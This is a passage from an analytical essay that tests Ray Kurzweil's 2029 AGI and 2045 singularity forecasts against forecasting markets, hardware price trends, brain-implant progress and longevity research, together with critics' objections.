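By 2025 Kurzweil had broadened his definition. In the TWiT interview he described AGI as a single system with the abilities of experts in every field, and said that AI would "match the best human capability". (The transcript gives his date for this as 2020, evidently a mistake for 2029.) He reportedly went further on the podcast Moonshots in January 2026. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he defined AGI as expertise in thousands of fields plus the ability to combine insights across them, and said that the Turing test only requires matching an ordinary person. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil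 2029 AGI Prediction* also reports that his definition included expertise in thousands of fields. Both are summaries, not transcripts, but they closely match what he told TWiT, so he very likely said something of the kind.

This is a much harder forecast than the one he gave Fridman. It is hard to reconcile with his email to Marcus, since the best poets are presumably among the experts in every field. An AI that passed a long Turing test in 2029 but wrote mediocre poetry would meet his 2024 definition but perhaps not his 2025 one.

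Kurzweil doesn't see much of a conflict. He told TWiT that AGI is "actually the same prediction" as the Turing test. His reasons go back to the wager. In Kapor and Kurzweil, he argued that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. He also argued that a machine at that level would "necessarily soar past it", because electronics are so much faster than neurons and machines can share what they learn instantly. If that were right, the two milestones would arrive close together and one date would do for both.

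AI has not developed in that order. Models were already solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve when nobody had yet shown that a model could pass for human over two hours. Expert ability and human imitation are evidently separate, and either could come first in a given field. Kurzweil's podcast forecast should fairly be scored by the test he described there, a long Turing test with a knowledgeable judge, and his later definition should be scored separately.

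He has also given an informal way to tell when AI has passed the test. In his 2005 book, and again in 2014, he predicted a period of premature claims that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk. He told TWiT that he expected this period to last about five years, that it had begun, and that by 2029 everyone would believe that AI had passed. Universal agreement is an oddly strict condition, and he is unlikely to get it, because some of the people who were saying in 2024 that AI would never pass will presumably still be saying so in 2029.

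### What other forecasters expect

Forecasts of when an AI will pass the Turing test are now close to Kurzweil's date. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users whether an AI would pass the Kapor wager's test by then, and by October 2025 they put the chance at 85%. On a separate Metaculus question about a long, informed, adversarial test, the median forecast was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

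Traders on Manifold were less confident. A market with the same title as Barnett's question stood at 55% in November 2025, according to a list of related markets in Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Wording can't explain much of that 30-point gap, so the two crowds must have disagreed. Another market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, counts only a win that the Long Now Foundation announces, and stood at 60% in July 2025. All these figures are at least a year old and predate the mathematical results of 2026.

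Forecasts for AI that can do everything people do are much later, and much of the difference comes from definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Asking about every occupation instead moved the date by 69 years, to 2116. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job.

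Late dates also have a more sensible explanation, which is that when a definition requires AI to do every task or every job, the date depends on the hardest one. An AI that outperformed people in 95% of occupations would still not meet that definition, while a Turing test needs only one machine that can hold a conversation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows the same effect. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The threshold in that question is fairly close to Kurzweil's recent definition of AGI, so by that definition his 2029 forecast is about two decades earlier than the panel's.

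| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the Kapor wager's test | Barnett, on Metaculus (October 2025) | 85% before 2030 |
| Same | Manifold (November 2025) | 55% before 2030 |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Metaculus (October 2025) | May 2029 |
| Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
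| Better and cheaper at every task | Grace and colleagues (late 2023) | 2047 |
| Better and cheaper in every occupation | Grace and colleagues (late 2023) | 2116 |

The later dates should get somewhat less weight, because most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

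It's hard to say how big the discount should be. Benchmarks and company revenue, which Todd also scored, are easier to improve than performance in every office job, so forecasters could underestimate progress on those measures and still be about right about office jobs. But the institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes solution and most of the year's other big results, so the same people might well give earlier dates today.

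## Where does 2045 come from, and is it on course?

Kurzweil got 2045 by projecting the falling price of computation forward until the computers built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. By that standard the forecast is far off course, because computation hasn't become cheaper nearly as fast as he expected. Progress on connecting brains to computers and extending human life is also behind his schedule. AI could still far surpass people before 2045 without merging with them.

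### The calculation behind the date

Kurzweil made the argument for 2045 in his 2005 book, and AI Impacts has reconstructed it. He estimated that a human brain does about 10¹⁶ (10 quadrillion) calculations per second, so ten billion brains, a round number for the human race, would do 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computation by the mid-2040s. His famous factor of a billion comes from supposing that the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, which is a billion times $1,000 and would therefore buy a billion times the computation of all human brains.

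| Step | Kurzweil's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Past price of computation | Price-performance doubling every three years, then two, then one | Measured |
| Future price | 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by the mid-2040s | Extrapolation |
| One brain | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | Rough estimate |
| Yearly spending on computers | $1 trillion | Guess |
| What counts as a singularity | A billion times all human brains | His choice |

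The brain estimate is very uncertain. In the questions and answers published with *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil mentioned estimates 100 times lower. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he calculated that simulating every connection between neurons would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times the brain estimate. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he gave a figure of 10²⁶ for humanity and conceded that "we could argue about this figure".

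The size of the brain estimate matters less than it seems to, at least on Kurzweil's own curve. The appendix gives a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 will buy: 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). Growth is so fast by the middle of the century that a brain estimate a thousand times higher delays the match with humanity by only about six years.

But the formula doesn't quite give 2045. Kurzweil himself takes it to mean that $1,000 of computing will match one brain around 2023 and the whole human race around 2049. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second per $1,000, so a trillion dollars would buy 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, not a billion times. The book is also inconsistent about spending, which is "already about one trillion dollars" a year in the appendix but does not reach a trillion until 2030 in the main text.

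AI Impacts raises a bigger problem, which is that Kurzweil gives no reason for setting the threshold at a billion times the capacity of all human brains. By his figures, the computers made each year would match all human brains by the early 2030s, but he thought this would not yet change human life profoundly enough.

### Why he expected growth to speed up

Kurzweil calls the general principle the law of accelerating returns. People use computers to learn how to build better computers, so each advance speeds up the next. In the appendix, V is the computation a fixed sum buys and W is knowledge about building computers. He assumes that V = c₁W and that knowledge grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially, like compound interest.

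He then assumes that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes each doubling take less time than the one before. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, and the 2005 calculation depends on it.

The weak point is the assumption that c₂ is constant, which means a given amount of computation always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much engineers have already discovered. If improvements get harder to find, c₂ falls, and growth can slow even while computers keep getting better.

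Kurzweil also considered equations in which knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date, but he rejected them because matter and energy are finite. So his singularity isn't a point where the mathematics breaks down, and nothing special happens to his curve in 2045.

### The two charts he showed Fridman

The first chart in Kurzweil's Lex Fridman Podcast interview showed the price-performance of computing from 1939 to 2021, in calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. Kurzweil pointed out that growth had continued through a world war and several recessions, while engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He dislikes calling this trend Moore's law because it began decades before Intel existed.

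The chart has a logarithmic scale, on which a straight line means a constant doubling time. Both men described the line as straight. A straight line over 80 years is impressive, but it shows ordinary exponential growth, and the 2005 calculation depends on a line that bends upwards.

More recent hardware is well below the 2005 curve. Epoch AI's study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years rather than every year. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 should buy 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched that January for $2,000, does about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, a thousandth of what the formula predicts for that price. Nvidia's highest figure for the card, which is for the very rough 4-bit arithmetic that AI can use, is still about 30 times too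 low.

If price-performance keeps doubling every two and a half years from there, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy between one-eighth and four times the capacity of all human brains, by Kurzweil's own count. He expected a billion times that capacity. Even spending ten times as much would still fall far short.

His second chart showed the training compute of the largest AI models from 2010 to 2022, which doubled about every six months. Kurzweil noted that training compute was growing faster than computation was getting cheaper, so "this has actually become a greater investment". Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only about 1.3, and most of the remaining factor of three has to come from bigger budgets. If spending tripled every year, a training run that cost $1 billion would cost $59 trillion ten years later, around half of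 the world's current annual output, so the trend can't last until 2045.

Better software is the most likely way for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast to come true. He correctly told Fridman that software gains multiply hardware gains. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued until 2045, it would more than make up for slow hardware progress. That is very uncertain, because developers may run out of easy improvements. The estimate is also about predicting text rather than intelligence in general.

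### A billion, a million or a thousand?

Kurzweil has kept the date but not the size of the change.

| Account | Promised gain | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A billionfold by 2045 | Machine intelligence made that year, compared with all human intelligence in 2005 |
| Computer History Museum, 2009 | A billionfold in 25 years | Computation per dollar |
| Futurism, undated | A billionfold by 2045 | "Our effective intelligence" |
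| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2022 | "Many millions fold" by 2045 | "Our intelligence" |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | A millionfold by 2045 | "Our intelligence" |
| Lifeboat Foundation, 2026 | A thousandfold by 2045 | Human intelligence after merging with AI |

The 2009 figure comes from the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) and clearly measures something else. The quotation about "effective intelligence" is in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*. The millionfold gain is in the publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 book, and ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report, repeated it in September 2026. The thousandfold gain is the least reliable entry. It comes from the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of a podcast, which also gives a thousandfold gain for 2035.

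The billionfold figure from 2005 can be converted into a gain per person. If everyone got an equal share of 2045's computers, each person would have a billion times the capacity of one brain. On that reading, the forecast gain has shrunk a thousandfold since 2005, and perhaps a millionfold. But the conversion works only if the computers count as part of the person and computation counts as intelligence.

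Over the 23 years from 2022, a billionfold gain means doubling about every 9 months, a millionfold gain every 14 months and a thousandfold gain every 28 months. At Epoch AI's rate, cheaper hardware alone would give a gain of about 600-fold. So the thousandfold promise roughly fits the measured hardware trend, while the larger ones depend on software or much more spending.

None of this shows how much smarter anybody would be, because no general rule converts computation into intelligence. A computer that runs a million times faster may only reach the same answer sooner. Some problems also get harder so quickly that extra computation barely helps. If a planner has to check every combination of yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the work, so a million times more computation handles only about 20 more choices. Extra computation helps much more with other problems, such as the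 Navier–Stokes problem, which 10,000 agents solved.

### Connecting brains to computers

In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, and the machine part of human intelligence to predominate at the start of the 2030s. Under his plan, nanobots would reach the brain through its capillaries, without surgery. Nobody has yet built a nanobot that can do this in a person.

Existing devices are surgical implants. Neuralink's has 1,024 electrodes, and the company said in September 2025 that 12 people had one. Its first user, Noland Arbaugh, controlled a computer cursor at about 8 bits per second. That is life-changing for a paralysed person, but it's much slower than talking.

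The 300 million modules Kurzweil counts in the neocortex come to about 300,000 for every electrode. If the number of electrodes doubled every year from 2025, an implant would have one per module in about 2043. He might not need that many, since he told Fridman he wanted to connect to the top level of the neocortex, which is fairly small. But counting electrodes leaves out the harder problem of putting useful thoughts into a brain, rather than reading intended movements from it.

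A merger would need a fast connection. If a person can exchange information only slowly with a very powerful AI, the AI does nearly all the thinking and the person reads the results, much as people do on a phone today.

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists Kurzweil as an adviser to Subsense, a brain–computer interface company, and quotes his view that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider objects that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you." Kurzweil answered a similar question from Fridman by asking whether he was the same person he had been at 10 or 20. That's a fair reply to the idea that any large change destroys a person, but it is weaker against a millionfold change, because a child's mind doesn't become an almost negligible part of the adult's.

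### Longevity escape velocity

This date has slipped by a few years since the podcast, where Kurzweil put it at the end of the 2020s. In July 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) put it at around 2032. A Ukrainian report from November, 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), still gives 2029, so Kurzweil may not be using one date consistently.

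According to that report, Kurzweil says research already gives people back about four months for every year they live. That rate would have to triple within a few years to reach escape velocity. Four months is close to the recent annual rise in life expectancy at birth worldwide, but that rise partly reflects fewer children dying young. Escape velocity requires adding a year of life each year for people who are already old, which is much harder.

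The epidemiologist Jay Olshansky disagrees with the forecast. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and his colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, is much more hopeful about future treatments, but says biologists still debate whether human lifespan has a fundamental limit.

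Even without a limit, 2032 looks too early. Gefen notes that most work on ageing is still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research, often on one disease rather than ageing as a whole. New drugs commonly take about ten years to get from these stages to patients. Kurzweil also wrongly predicted in 2005 that biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, when we would "overcome most major diseases" and dramatically slow ageing.

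Kurzweil expects AI and simulated biology to make the difference this time, but his main example, Moderna's Covid vaccine, doesn't support him. Moderna settled on the vaccine's sequence about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. It could do this so quickly because researchers already knew from years of laboratory work on related coronaviruses that they wanted the spike protein, and which two small changes would hold it in shape. Moderna did not find the sequence by simulating what billions of mRNAs would do to a human being.

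### Objections, and what Kurzweil says to them

No exponential trend continues forever. The economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2005) noted in *Singularity draft review* that the chip industry's plans then covered perhaps another 100-fold increase in computing power. Kurzweil replies that engineers have always found a new kind of hardware when the old one reached its limits. He adds that the physical limits are remote, since a cubic inch of carbon-nanotube circuitry could outperform a brain by a factor of about a hundred million. This shows that computing power has room to grow, but not that engineers will achieve that growth by 2045.

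Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that faster hardware doesn't by itself produce the software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought that human-level AI would require understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and that detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045. Kurzweil had answered this objection in 2005, saying that brain scanning was improving exponentially and that it was "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

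Allen was right about the brain, since scientists don't have such models and neuroscience has progressed far more slowly than Kurzweil expected. But language models have improved greatly without that understanding, so his objection is now much weaker against human-level AI. It still applies to the merger, because extending a neocortex requires knowing how it works.

Quiggin himself makes an economic argument, which depends on how much more computation people buy as it gets cheaper. If halving the price makes them buy more than twice as much, they spend more on computing in total and its share of the economy grows. Eventually most of the economy could improve at the speed of computers, which would be something like a singularity. If they buy less than twice as much, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy continues as before. Steady growth continues only if the fall in price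 and the rise in purchases nearly cancel out, which is why he calls it a knife-edge.

Quiggin republished the review in October 2026, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), and again in November. In the introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he judged it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but said no one could tell for sure.

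This matters for 2045 because Kurzweil's totals depend on spending staying high as prices collapse. He would presumably answer that "everything of importance" will become information technology, as he put it in 2005. That has happened to music and photography. It's much less true of housing, transport or clinical trials, and merging brains with computers would take many clinical trials.

### Could AI surpass people without a merger?

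The opposite objection is that 2045 is too late. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and these machines would leave human intelligence far behind. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger jefftk (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that such an intelligence explosion will start in 2027.

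Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites a September 2026 article in which the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that an intelligence explosion isn't imminent. Research sped up by AI may still have to wait for new chips, power stations and experiments.

Kurzweil's account is similar to Good's. In 2005 he wrote that machines would redesign themselves faster and faster until unenhanced people could no longer follow, and that this would "mark the Singularity". That description doesn't require anyone to connect a brain to a computer. The publisher of his 2024 book says AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, so on his current timetable AI would far surpass unenhanced people years before 2045.

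The best reason not to rule out Kurzweil's 2045 date is that a superintelligent AI might solve problems in nanotechnology and neuroscience that would take people a century. The slow progress of today's brain implants would then be a poor guide to future progress. But the AI would still have to show that its nanobots were safe inside a living brain, and some of that testing would take years unless simulation could replace human trials.
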